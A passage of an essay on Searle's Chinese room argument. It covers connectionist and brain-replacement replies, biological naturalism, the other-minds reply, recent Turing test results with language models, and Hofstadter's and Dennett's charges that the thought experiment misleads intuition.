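Searle also answered that a serial machine can compute any function a parallel machine can. Suppose three people each work out a new number at the same moment, using one another's old numbers. One person can get the same results by working them out in turn and keeping the old numbers on paper until all three are done. In 1990, researchers usually ran their networks on ordinary serial computers in this way. The operator could therefore perform any computation a network does, and he would still not understand Chinese.

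Churchland and Churchland found the gym less convincing than the room. Like defenders of the systems reply, they pointed out that no single neuron understands English either. They also thought the gym was far too small. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections on average. With a person for each neuron and a fast-running child for each connection, the system would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone did build it and modelled all its pathways on a human brain, they thought we should assume by default that this "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain" would think. They weren't certain, because their theory of how brains work might be wrong.

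Searle accepted that a large enough gym might develop mental features that its members lack, but he thought this "has nothing to do with computation". The serial operator would do the same computation, so if the gym had a mind and the operator didn't, something other than computation must explain the difference. This is a good answer to the claim that networks are exempt from his argument because they work in parallel. It doesn't show that the gym would have no mind, or that nothing would understand Chinese when the operator worked alone.

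The claim that networks don't manipulate symbols is also a weaker defense against Searle's argument than Churchland and Churchland hoped. When a network runs on a digital computer, the computer follows explicit rules for handling numerals, and the operator can follow the same rules. If the Churchlands meant that a *physical* network can think, Searle had already agreed that it might.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several other defences of brain-like systems. Andy Clark agreed with Searle that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but thought a functionalist theory could still succeed if it described the mind in finer detail, at the level of neural networks. Ray Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains don't understand, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. David Cole imagined that his own neurons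 were conscious and could think only in Chinese. They might wrongly find it absurd that together they produced someone who understood English.

### Copeland's simulation fallacy

Copeland thought Searle's appeal to serial computers contained two mistakes. He set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The operator can simulate a serial computer, and a serial computer can simulate any network, so the operator can simulate the network.
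2. Simulating the network doesn't enable the operator to understand Chinese.
3. So the network doesn't understand Chinese.

One mistake is the familiar one of inferring that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because the operator doesn't. The other is inferring that what is true of a simulation is also true of the thing it simulates, which would be a mistake even if we were sure that nothing in the room understood Chinese.

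Searle had often warned against the reverse step, assuming that a simulation has the abilities of the original. A stomach can digest a pizza, but a simulation of digestion can't. Copeland pointed out that for the same reason we can't assume that the original lacks whatever its simulation lacks.

Searle's water pipes are another example, if we accept his account of them. He held that they simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker but understand nothing. If the network doesn't understand because a simulation of it doesn't, then by the same reasoning the Chinese speaker doesn't understand Chinese because the pipes don't, which Searle obviously didn't believe.

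As an exception, Copeland allowed that a sufficiently exact simulation of a computation is itself that computation, just as adding two numbers on paper is really adding them. Anyone who thinks a network understands Chinese purely because of its computation must therefore agree that if an exact simulation didn't understand, neither would the network. Copeland denied that this helps Searle, because he thought real people passing tokens could never exactly simulate a network with perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> connections. He argued that if we simply stipulate that they can, we are imagining a world so unlike ours that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about it.

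This argument is convincing about the gym as a practical project, but less convincing about networks run on digital computers. These networks perform specified calculations on numbers with a fixed number of digits, and an operator who did the same calculations would get the same digits, however long he took. Living neurons, however, respond to continuously varying signals, which a digital program may only approximate.

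Searle had also worded his conclusion more carefully than Copeland's version suggests. He wrote that if the operator doesn't understand Chinese "solely by virtue of doing the computations", then neither do the parallel systems. That leaves open whether a network understands for some other reason, such as what it is made of. On this reading, Searle is arguing that if the same computation can take place without understanding, the computation can't be enough to produce it. He isn't inferring that the original lacks whatever its simulation lacks. His reasoning is valid, but it needs a case in which the computation takes place and *nothing* understands, and the operator can report only on his own understanding.

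## What Searle says brains have and programs lack

Searle thought the water pipes copied the pattern of a Chinese speaker's nerve firings but lacked the causal powers of her brain. By causal powers he meant whatever physical capacities of brains produce understanding and consciousness. He couldn't say what these were, because he thought scientists knew little about how brains produce mental states. As an example of the sort of process he had in mind, he wrote in 1990 that some kinds of thirst are caused by certain nerve cells in the hypothalamus, which fire in response to a peptide called angiotensin II. He added that, as far as anyone knew, every mental event came from specific neurons in a specific arrangement.

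A functionalist can accept this account of human thirst and still hold that something other than angiotensin II might play the same role, just as a balance wheel can keep time in a watch instead of a quartz crystal. Searle needed a further reason to think that the chemistry matters and not only the role it plays.

### What follows if brains cause minds

In 1990 Searle drew three conclusions about causal powers from axiom 4, that brains cause minds, and conclusion 1, that programs are not enough for minds:

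- **Conclusion 2:** Anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. This needs only axiom 4. Brains have the power to cause minds, so anything else that causes them must have that power too.
- **Conclusion 3:** An artificial brain would have to duplicate these powers, and couldn't do so just by running a program. The first half applies conclusion 2 to artefacts. The second half follows from conclusion 1, because a program that supplied the powers would be enough for a mind.
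- **Conclusion 4:** Human brains don't produce minds solely by running a program. If they did, the program would be enough for a mind, contrary to conclusion 1.

Searle compared conclusion 2 to the claim that an electric engine must have at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. The electric engine doesn't need pistons or a fuel tank. Similarly, an artificial brain would need the power to cause a mind but not the brain's other powers. Conclusion 2 is therefore true but nearly uninformative, since it gives us no way to find out whether a particular machine has that power. Conclusions 3 and 4 are more informative, but they depend on conclusion 1, which depends on the disputed axiom 3. Someone who rejects that axiom can agree that brains cause minds and hold that they do so by running the right program.

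Searle's view does not imply that only living tissue can think. He wrote that, for all we know, silicon chips or vacuum tubes might think too, and he regarded the issue as "up for grabs". In 1980 he had allowed that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff. He compared the question to whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's, which only research can answer.

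Some of his critics at Berkeley had gone further in what he called the many mansions reply. They said that his argument applied only to the computers of the day. They expected that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes produce intentionality, and that these devices would be artificial intelligence.

Searle's only real objection to this reply was that it "trivializes the project of strong AI". Strong AI had been the precise thesis that mental processes are computations over formal symbols. His critics were now using the name for anything artificial that produces cognition, which left him no thesis to test. He was right that the reply abandons strong AI. But his answer is somewhat encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to know whether machines will ever understand Chinese, because he didn't deny that they might.

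### Simulation and duplication

Searle thought people credit programs with minds because they confuse simulating something with duplicating it. A programmer could simulate the action of peptides in the hypothalamus down to the last synapse. But Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated engine to move a car or a simulated stomach to digest a pizza.

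An artificial heart complicates this contrast. It may be made of plastic and metal, but it pumps blood, whereas a computer model of a heart does not. Searle can accept this easily, because the artificial heart has the causal power that matters. However, we can recognise it as a duplicate only because we know that a heart's job is to pump blood. It is much less clear what the job of understanding is. If it were to produce real Chinese answers, the room would already be doing it. Searle thought that understanding was something further, which in people normally lies behind the answers.

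Calculation is a harder case for Searle. A participant in the online discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* asked whether a simulated calculator adds and multiplies. It does, since its answers are as good as the original's. Searle had already allowed that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". He could say the same of the simulation and conclude that calculating in this sense doesn't require understanding. He would keep his view of understanding, but he would be conceding that for some activities a simulation is as good as the real thing.

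The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued more generally in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a simulation of something is guaranteed to be the real thing only if computation is all that thing requires. He also considered the objection that simulated rain might feel wet to a simulated person. He answered that this assumes a simulated person can feel anything, which is the point in dispute.

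### Organisational invariance

Chalmers stated his distinction between hurricanes and causal loops as a general test in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He called the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another its causal topology. A property is an organisational invariant if any change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property. Such changes include stretching the system, moving it, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

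Flying is not an organisational invariant, because we could put an aeroplane on the ground without changing how its parts affect one another. Digestion isn't one either, because if we gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop digesting food. A detailed enough simulation shares the causal topology of the original, so on Chalmers's principle it will have all the original's organisational invariants and will merely simulate its other properties.

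Searle's examples are all processes that fail this test, so we can't draw conclusions about understanding from them unless understanding fails it too. He wrote that intentionality is as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on its biochemistry. But we count something as lactation only if it produces milk, and nobody has identified a substance that understanding must produce, so the pizza and petrol examples illustrate Searle's view but don't support it.

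Chalmers gave different arguments for different mental properties. He held that belief, learning and perception consist in playing a causal role, so anything with the same causal topology has them, given the right surroundings. If understanding is like these, a good enough simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle would reject this argument because it assumes functionalism. Chalmers agreed that conscious experience probably can't be defined by its causal role, so for consciousness he relied on a thought experiment about replacing neurons. That second argument also applies to understanding if, as Searle came to think, understanding involves consciousness.

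### Replacing a brain cell by cell

In 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, each chip having the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He wrote that you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes replacing a brain's cells with chips in stages. The first chip takes in electrical signals and chemical ions, computes a result and converts it into the right electrical and chemical outputs. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring cells, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. As the replaced region grows, biochemistry remains only at its edges, and in the end no living cells are left.

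Suppose the patient is a Chinese speaker reading about the burnt hamburger. With one chip in her brain, she says that the man didn't eat it, and surely she still understands the story. With half her neurons replaced, she gives the same answer and can explain why he stormed out. She does just as well when all of them are gone. If she understands nothing at that point, her understanding must have disappeared somewhere on the way. Searle has five possible answers:

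| What happens to the patient | What Searle has to accept |
|---|---|
| Her behaviour breaks down | The chips can't do the neurons' work, so the case tells us nothing about a perfect replacement |
| Her understanding vanishes all at once | One cell, or even a few molecules, separates full understanding from none |
| It fades without her noticing | A rational person can be wrong about most of what is in her own mind |
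| It fades and she notices, but can't say so | She has new thoughts that make no difference to how her brain works |
| She goes on understanding | Silicon can have the right causal powers, and he must explain why the room lacks them |

Chalmers thought a sudden loss would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know. To show what was wrong with unnoticed fading, he imagined Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. Chalmers found it very implausible that someone could reason perfectly well and be so wrong about his own experience. He pointed out that blind people who insist they can see have impaired reasoning. Mistakes about understanding are more common, since people often think they have understood a text when they haven't. But questioning usually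 reveals their mistake, and it would never reveal the patient's.

Searle described the fourth possibility in 1992. Doctors hold up a red object, and the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the brain could account for this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle would hardly attribute the thought to the chips. The patient therefore has beliefs and desires that correspond to no change in how his brain functions. This is awkward for Searle, who had accused strong AI of a form of dualism because it treats the mind as independent of the brain's physical properties.

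In a second version, surgeons install a silicon copy of one brain circuit beside the original, with a switch between them. If the material affected experience, flipping the switch might turn the patient's experience of an apple from red to blue and back. But the patient would never remark on it, because both circuits affect the rest of the brain identically. Chalmers thought it absurd that a patient paying full attention could fail to notice such a change.

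Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, did not find this absurd, because introspection might well miss a real change if the signals reaching the brain areas responsible for introspection stay the same. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, also rejected the argument. He pointed out that a simulated furnace can't heat a real house, and thought we imagine that thinking is different only because nobody but the thinker can observe it.

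These objections are strong against treating the patient's reports as evidence, because the chips guarantee the same reports whether or not her experience changes. But Chalmers presented his argument as a matter of plausibility, not proof, and it does show that denying understanding to the silicon brain has implausible consequences.

The fifth answer fits best with what Searle said about silicon. He could accept that the patient still understands Chinese and attribute this to the physical powers of the chips, not to their program. But Chalmers extended the series with a case in which tiny demons replace the neurons one by one, then take over each other's work until a single demon does it all, keeping track with marks on paper. The result is the Chinese room with a brain simulation as its rule book. Searle would have to say where in this series understanding stops, and which physical difference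 stops it.

### Can chips do a neuron's job?

The first answer has become the most popular among defenders of a biological view. Seth draws on Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, two philosophers who doubt that silicon could reproduce everything neurons do. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by diffusing through cell membranes, so silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it at a huge number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties their signals to their metabolism.

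The second example is less convincing than the first. A chip could send the same protective signals without needing the protection, if its designers could predict when the neuron would have sent them. Chalmers also argued that brains are too noisy for mental processes to depend on extremely precise values, so a digital approximation should be good enough.

Even if no chip could do what a neuron does, Chalmers's principle might still be true. It concerns only systems that share a brain's organisation, and Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that perhaps only neurons and similar cells can have that organisation. In that case the principle would give no reason to think a computer could be conscious. Searle would be right that the material matters in practice, but only because of what it can do.

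### Biological naturalism today

"Biological naturalism" was originally Searle's name for his view that conscious states are higher-level features of brain processes. Seth uses it for the stronger claim that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He doesn't require a conscious machine to be carbon-based, but he thinks it would have to be alive in some relevant sense, a condition Searle did not set.

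Seth also suggests what the brain's special powers might be. Living cells continually rebuild themselves and maintain their own boundaries, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. He argues that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, including those from inside the body, and that these predictions help to keep the organism alive. He also links emotions to the regulation of the body. He connects prediction with the self-maintenance of cells through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory that living things persist by keeping their sensory signals from becoming too surprising. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, but Seth sees no such division between software and hardware in a brain.

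In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, a commentary on the article, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the biological view but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation for it. A male funnel-web spider can spend years in his den ambushing prey. Staying there would minimize surprises, but he has to leave to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was right. Godfrey-Smith concludes that action doesn't serve prediction. If he is right, defenders of the biological view need a different account of how life produces experience.

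Other commentators question whether consciousness requires life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If machines can also have a property, it can't explain why they must lack minds. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could run on. *If machines cannot be conscious, how would we know?* asks biological naturalists for predictions that experiments could test. Searle's conclusion 2 supplies none, because it doesn't specify which powers to look for. Schwitzgebel similarly complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) that it isn't always clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why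 it matters.

According to *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (Chirimuuta, 2026), Ned Block now describes the dispute as one about whether consciousness depends on the computational role or on the material that plays it. Chalmers's test raises a similar question, but Block's is about consciousness, whereas the Chinese room was originally about understanding. Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he thinks is mainly about what a system can do. On this view, a good enough simulation may really be intelligent, and he allows that computers can, in a sense, play chess without understanding it as people do. His argument supports Searle's claim about understanding Chinese only if understanding a sentence requires conscious experience, and not just the ability to use the sentence correctly.

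## The other-minds reply and the evidence of behaviour

We can't observe another person's understanding. If a friend hears a story about a burnt hamburger and laughs at the idea of leaving a tip, we conclude that she understood it. Supporters of the other-minds reply think behaviour is our only way of knowing that anyone understands anything. A computer could in principle pass the same tests, so if we credit her with understanding, they say, we must credit the computer too.

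Searle thought the other-minds reply deserved only a short answer. When he attributed mental states to other people, the question for him was "what it is that I am attributing to them", not how he knew they had such states. He argued that it couldn't be just computation and its output, because both occur in the room without understanding. He also accused his critics of feigning anaesthesia, and said that psychologists take for granted that minds exist and can be known, much as physicists do with physical objects.

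Searle is right that passing a test for understanding is not the same as understanding. A fever is a raised body temperature, and we detect it with a thermometer. If a child holds the thermometer against a radiator, the reading goes up even though nobody has a fever.

But Searle's critics can accept this and still argue that anyone who treats behaviour as evidence of understanding in people needs a reason not to do so in machines. Searle's reason is that the room gives perfect answers without understanding Chinese. Anyone who accepts the systems reply or the virtual-mind reply will say he hasn't shown that the room lacks understanding, so his answer to the other-minds reply depends on his answers to those two.

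What we mean by understanding also limits how we could know that someone has it. Searle came to tie understanding to consciousness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that is awkward for this view. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer 12, but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If understanding is a matter of experience, you misunderstood the question but still answered it correctly. Philosophers also discuss zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If zombies understand nothing, you could not tell from conversation whether someone understands English.

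### Similar stuff

Searle had evidence besides behaviour for attributing mental states to others. He thought we find it natural to attribute them to apes and dogs for roughly two reasons. We can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that they are made of stuff like ours, with eyes, noses and skin. Both reasons apply even more strongly to other people. You know from your own case that one human brain comes with understanding, and your friend has the same kind of brain. This undermines the other-minds reply, which assumes that we judge people only by their behaviour.

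*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends a modern version of the reply. It argues that if a machine matched people on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to treat the machine and people differently based on performance alone. That seems correct, but Searle didn't rely on performance alone. The paper also acknowledges that the machine's behaviour could have explanations other than consciousness, including a very sophisticated simulation without experience. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires biology may find that explanation simpler.

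Similarity to your own brain is limited evidence of a mind, though. Your brain is a single example, and you don't know which of its features matter. The similarity gives you good reason to think other people have minds and some reason to think dogs do. You have no such reason to think a silicon chip has a mind, but that isn't evidence that it lacks one.

### Learning how the robot works

Searle made his largest concession to behavioural evidence in his answer to the combination reply, which imagines a robot that has a simulated brain and acts just like a person. He agreed that we would credit the robot with a mind "pending some reason not to", but he thought that discovering it ran a formal program would be such a reason.

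Searle treated behaviour as real evidence that a later discovery can defeat. Evidence can be defeated in two ways. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the painter tells you she painted it white, you have evidence that it isn't red. If you notice a red lamp shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking it red, but it might still be red. Discovering that a program explains a robot's behaviour seems to work like noticing the lamp. We had explained the behaviour by assuming that the robot had a mind, and Searle thought that once we could explain it by the program, the assumption would be "unwarranted and unnecessary".

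The same reasoning could undermine our grounds for crediting people with minds. A complete account of the neurons in your friend's head would explain how her mouth moves when she responds to a joke about hamburgers, without mentioning hamburgers. We wouldn't conclude that she had missed the joke, because we think her neurons are how she understood it. A program makes a mind unnecessary for explaining behaviour only if running the program isn't a way of having a mind, and that is the conclusion of the Chinese room argument.

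Other discoveries would defeat the evidence whether or not Searle's argument works. If the robot's answers came by radio from a woman in the next building, they would still show understanding, but it would be hers. Searle made the robot sound like such a case when he called it a "mechanical dummy", but the operator, unlike a ventriloquist, doesn't know what the words mean.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Searle's view ought to apply even to a spouse of many years who turned out to have a computer inside. People might well refuse to stop believing that such a spouse understands them. Steven Pinker mentions a television story whose hero knows from the start that his companion is an android and falls in love anyway. Such stories show how strongly behaviour affects us, but they don't establish whether the android understands anything.

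### Turing and the polite convention

Turing had already dealt with a more extreme demand. In a lecture in 1949, Geoffrey Jefferson had refused to accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing (1950) replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, you could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that a man thinks only by being that man. Instead of arguing about this forever, he wrote, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to accept his test rather than doubt that other people have minds.

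Searle wasn't asking for certainty, so he can reject the choice. He can trust fallible evidence about other people, including evidence from their brains, and still think the evidence about computers is weaker.

Turing's example of an oral examination is more useful. An examiner asks the sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its first line. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Teachers use such questions to find out whether a pupil has learned something "parrot fashion". Each follow-up makes it less likely that the machine is playing back a recording, so a long conversation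 is evidence about how the machine arrives at its answers as well as about their quality.

Turing also remarked that if someone became the machine and described their feelings to the world, nobody would be justified in taking any notice. Thirty years later, Searle asked readers to accept a report of this kind when he said that he would not understand Chinese while running the program.

### Intelligent aliens

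We cannot appeal to shared biology as evidence that a speaker from another planet understands language. Suppose visitors with nothing like neurons in their heads arrive, learn Chinese and start making jokes about hamburgers. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that it may be risky to offend them by withholding judgement about whether they understand until after a brain scan or a post-mortem.

Searle accepted that Martians might have intentionality and called this an empirical question, but it is hard to see what research would answer it. He would have to find out whether the Martians' chemistry produces understanding or merely carries out a program, and he couldn't say what to look for. In practice he would have to rely on their behaviour, at least at first, and a supporter of the other-minds reply will ask why he shouldn't judge a computer the same way.

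*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a thought experiment in which explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon and bring it back to Earth. Scientists discover an agent inside and engineer a way for a person to interact with the agent. This puts us in the position we are already in with an octopus, where we can at least recognise purposes in what the creature does, though it doesn't settle whether the agent is conscious.

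Rapaport applies the comparison to language models. He quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote in 1976 that if a Martian or a robot learned to speak a human language, we could attribute knowledge of what the language means to it "with as much right as" to a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms were. Rapaport thinks that if talking to extraterrestrials were exactly like talking to language models, we would have to give the same answer about both.

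Comparing a language model to alien visitors overlooks how each came to talk as it does. Visitors who had developed their own language and science would resemble us without having copied us. A language model's sentences resemble ours because engineers trained it on ours, so we should expect some resemblance whether or not it understands what it says. This weakens the behavioural evidence for understanding without assuming that programs can't understand. Some evidence remains, since answering a new question well takes more than repeating old sentences. The same reasoning would apply to a Martian who had learned everything from our books.

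### Could evolution have favoured understanding?

Natural selection raises another difficulty for Searle because it depends on what organisms do. A predator can't distinguish prey that understands its surroundings from prey that only processes information and runs away just as fast. Searle held that something made of pipes and valves could behave exactly as we do and understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that understanding would then have given our ancestors no advantage, which makes its evolution puzzling. Understanding would also seem to be epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects of its own.

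The objection is weaker than it looks. Bats fly without feathers, but nobody infers that feathers make no difference to birds. Selection can favour a feature because an animal uses it to do something useful, even if another animal could do the same thing without it. Searle could say that our ancestors coped with the world by understanding it, and that they had no competitors that ran a program instead. He described our mental states as causing our behaviour, so he thought understanding affected what we do.

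The puzzle is harder to avoid if two creatures have the same inner organisation and behaviour, and differ only in whether they have experiences. Their organisation then seems to explain everything they do. But Searle's original claim was about understanding, and he denied that the operator's rule book works the way a brain does.

If Searle answers the other-minds reply in this way, it becomes harder to tell from a machine's behaviour whether it understands. Brains may have come to hold conversations through understanding, but engineers may have found a way to build machines that converse without it, just as they built aeroplanes that fly without feathers.

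### Machines now pass the Turing test

In its original form, the other-minds reply was about what a computer could do "in principle". Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two language models had passed the test. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from an online research platform, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

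Some models had only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had a persona to play, an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a 15-minute experiment with 205 new participants and 396 games. A machine that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would win about half the time.

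| Machine | Instructions | Wins in 5 minutes | Wins in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 1960s rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | Not tested |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people were. But interrogators rarely examined their witnesses as Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most likely to be right. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making mistakes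 as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". A machine could understand every question and still lose because it wrote like an encyclopedia.

Later Turing test results vary with the setting. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model passed in Finnish, with judges correct in 47% of their final verdicts, though there were only 36 games. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people in group chats told machines from humans with 72% accuracy. Machines were less convincing in speech. In the English part of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers.

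*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and 70% figure often cited as Turing's pass mark come from his prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from the test itself. The test allows longer or more expert questioning, which would be better evidence of understanding than small talk.

### What a model says about itself

One could also ask the machine whether it understands, since Searle's argument relies on the operator's report that he doesn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. The encyclopedia concludes that a system which argues that it can't understand anything won't pass the Turing test.

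That exchange is now dated, and the obstacle was never serious. As Jones and Bergen note, a model with no instructions would fail the test by admitting that it was an AI. With a page of instructions, it will claim to be a young person with a life outside the conversation. Its makers can also train it to say that it understands or that it doesn't.

A report is evidence only if it is more likely when it is true than when it is false. In terms of probability, a model's denial changes the odds that it understands by the factor

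P(denial | it understands) / P(denial | it doesn't understand).

Suppose a company trains a model to deny understanding, and the model does so 95% of the time whether or not it understands. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the denial does not change the odds that the model understands. A claim to understand would be equally uninformative if the company had trained the model to make it.

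Leaving the question out of the special training wouldn't solve the problem, because the text from which models learn is full of people describing what it is like to fall in love or finally grasp an idea. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine, and suggested that models may easily imitate such descriptions for this reason.

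Children also learn from other people when to say "I understand". But a teacher can check the claim by asking the child to solve the next problem, and we can check a model's claims about its abilities in the same way. If it says it can read Finnish, we can give it a Finnish newspaper. We have no comparable check on a claim to *experience* understanding. The operator's report is more credible because he is an English speaker describing his own ignorance, and the Chinese rule book has no influence on what he tells us in English. A language model has no such independent way to report on itself, since the same training produces its answers about hamburgers and about itself.

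## Whether the room misleads intuition

Searle often relied on what seems obvious, for instance that a person together with some bits of paper can't understand Chinese if the person doesn't. In his 1980 comment on the article, Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a thought experiment that leads its audience towards a particular reaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came up with the term while discussing the room with Hofstadter. Dennett liked using intuition pumps himself, but he thought Searle had won people over by presenting his case misleadingly.

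To defend this objection, a critic has to explain what misleads people. Different critics have blamed the room's slowness, the simple rule book that readers tend to picture, the operator's point of view, and the everyday concept of understanding. Each of these explanations could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Five knobs

In *The Mind's I*, Hofstadter described the room as one product of an imaginary thought-experiment generator with five knobs. Turning a knob changes one feature of the story, and we can then check whether our verdict changes too. If it changes along with something that shouldn't matter to understanding, we have reason to distrust it. Hofstadter compared the room with two variations:

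| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's demon | The enlarged brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Nerve firings | Nerve firings |
| Size | A room | A brain | The Earth |
| Operator | Human-sized | Tiny demon | Human-sized |
| Speed | A step every few seconds | Extremely fast | Human pace |

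Haugeland devised the first variation, in which a woman's neurons need a demon's help, and Searle agreed that she understands Chinese. Hofstadter imagined the demon shouting that she is merely a puppet and that nobody should listen to her. Searle ignores this demon and believes the woman, but in his own room he believes the operator and ignores the Chinese answers.

Hofstadter then imagined the woman's brain enlarged to the size of the Earth, so that a human-sized demon could do the work at a human pace. He thought anyone who had accepted that the woman understood should still accept it.

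Searle could agree that the enlarged brain understands, provided that it kept its causal powers. But a planet-sized brain that takes centuries to answer a question, with an ignorant man running between its synapses, looks about as unlikely to understand anything as the room does. If it does understand, then size, slowness and an ignorant operator are no evidence against understanding in the room either. The room still differs from the enlarged brain in material and level of detail. Searle denied that water pipes copying the brain synapse by synapse would understand, so his verdict seems to depend on the material. This is his claim about causal powers, and it needs a separate argument.

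Changing the details of the thought experiment can expose a bad reason for a verdict, but it can't show which verdict is right. Paul Thagard proposed in 2013 that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one.

### Slowness

Dennett (1987) argued in *Fast Thinking* that a creature too slow to work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Only its speed relative to its surroundings matters, so in a universe where everything happened a hundred times more slowly, the creature could think a hundred times more slowly without being any less intelligent.

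Dennett imagined two machines running the same program, one made of beer cans and string and about a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. He thought we might therefore say that the fast machine literally has a mind and the slow one doesn't.

He even suspected that only organic brains would be fast enough. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the day. The number might be much higher if molecules inside each neuron also process information. He was prepared to bet that anything as clever in real time as C3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it from somewhere. On this view biochemistry matters because it is fast, which was not Searle's reason. Language models have since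 passed Turing tests, though these lasted only five minutes, so speed is no longer an obstacle to conversation.

Steven Pinker thought the room's slowness misleads us. He compared the room to the Churchlands' magnet, which moves too slowly to make visible light. In a 1997 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he wrote that Searle had slowed the mental computations until "we humans no longer think of it as understanding". If Pinker is right, the room might understand Chinese. Dennett could agree that the room has no mind but deny that this tells us anything about a fast computer.

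Maudlin disagreed with Dennett, arguing that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Searle was also asking about understanding, not quick thinking. Someone who needs a week and a dictionary to read a page of Russian can still understand it by the end.

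The operator could apply a billion rules a second and still not know what 汉堡 means. Slowness may partly explain why readers don't credit the whole *system* with understanding, but it doesn't explain the operator's ignorance.

### Lookup tables and programs

Hofstadter also accused Searle of a conjuring trick. Searle first asks readers to imagine carrying out an existing program like Schank's by hand, which would take days or months of tedious work. He then moves on to a program that could pass the Turing test without mentioning how much larger it would have to be, so readers still picture a man with a few sheets of paper. Hofstadter thought that if they pictured billions of pages instead, they would see that nearly all the understanding must be in the symbols on paper rather than in the operator.

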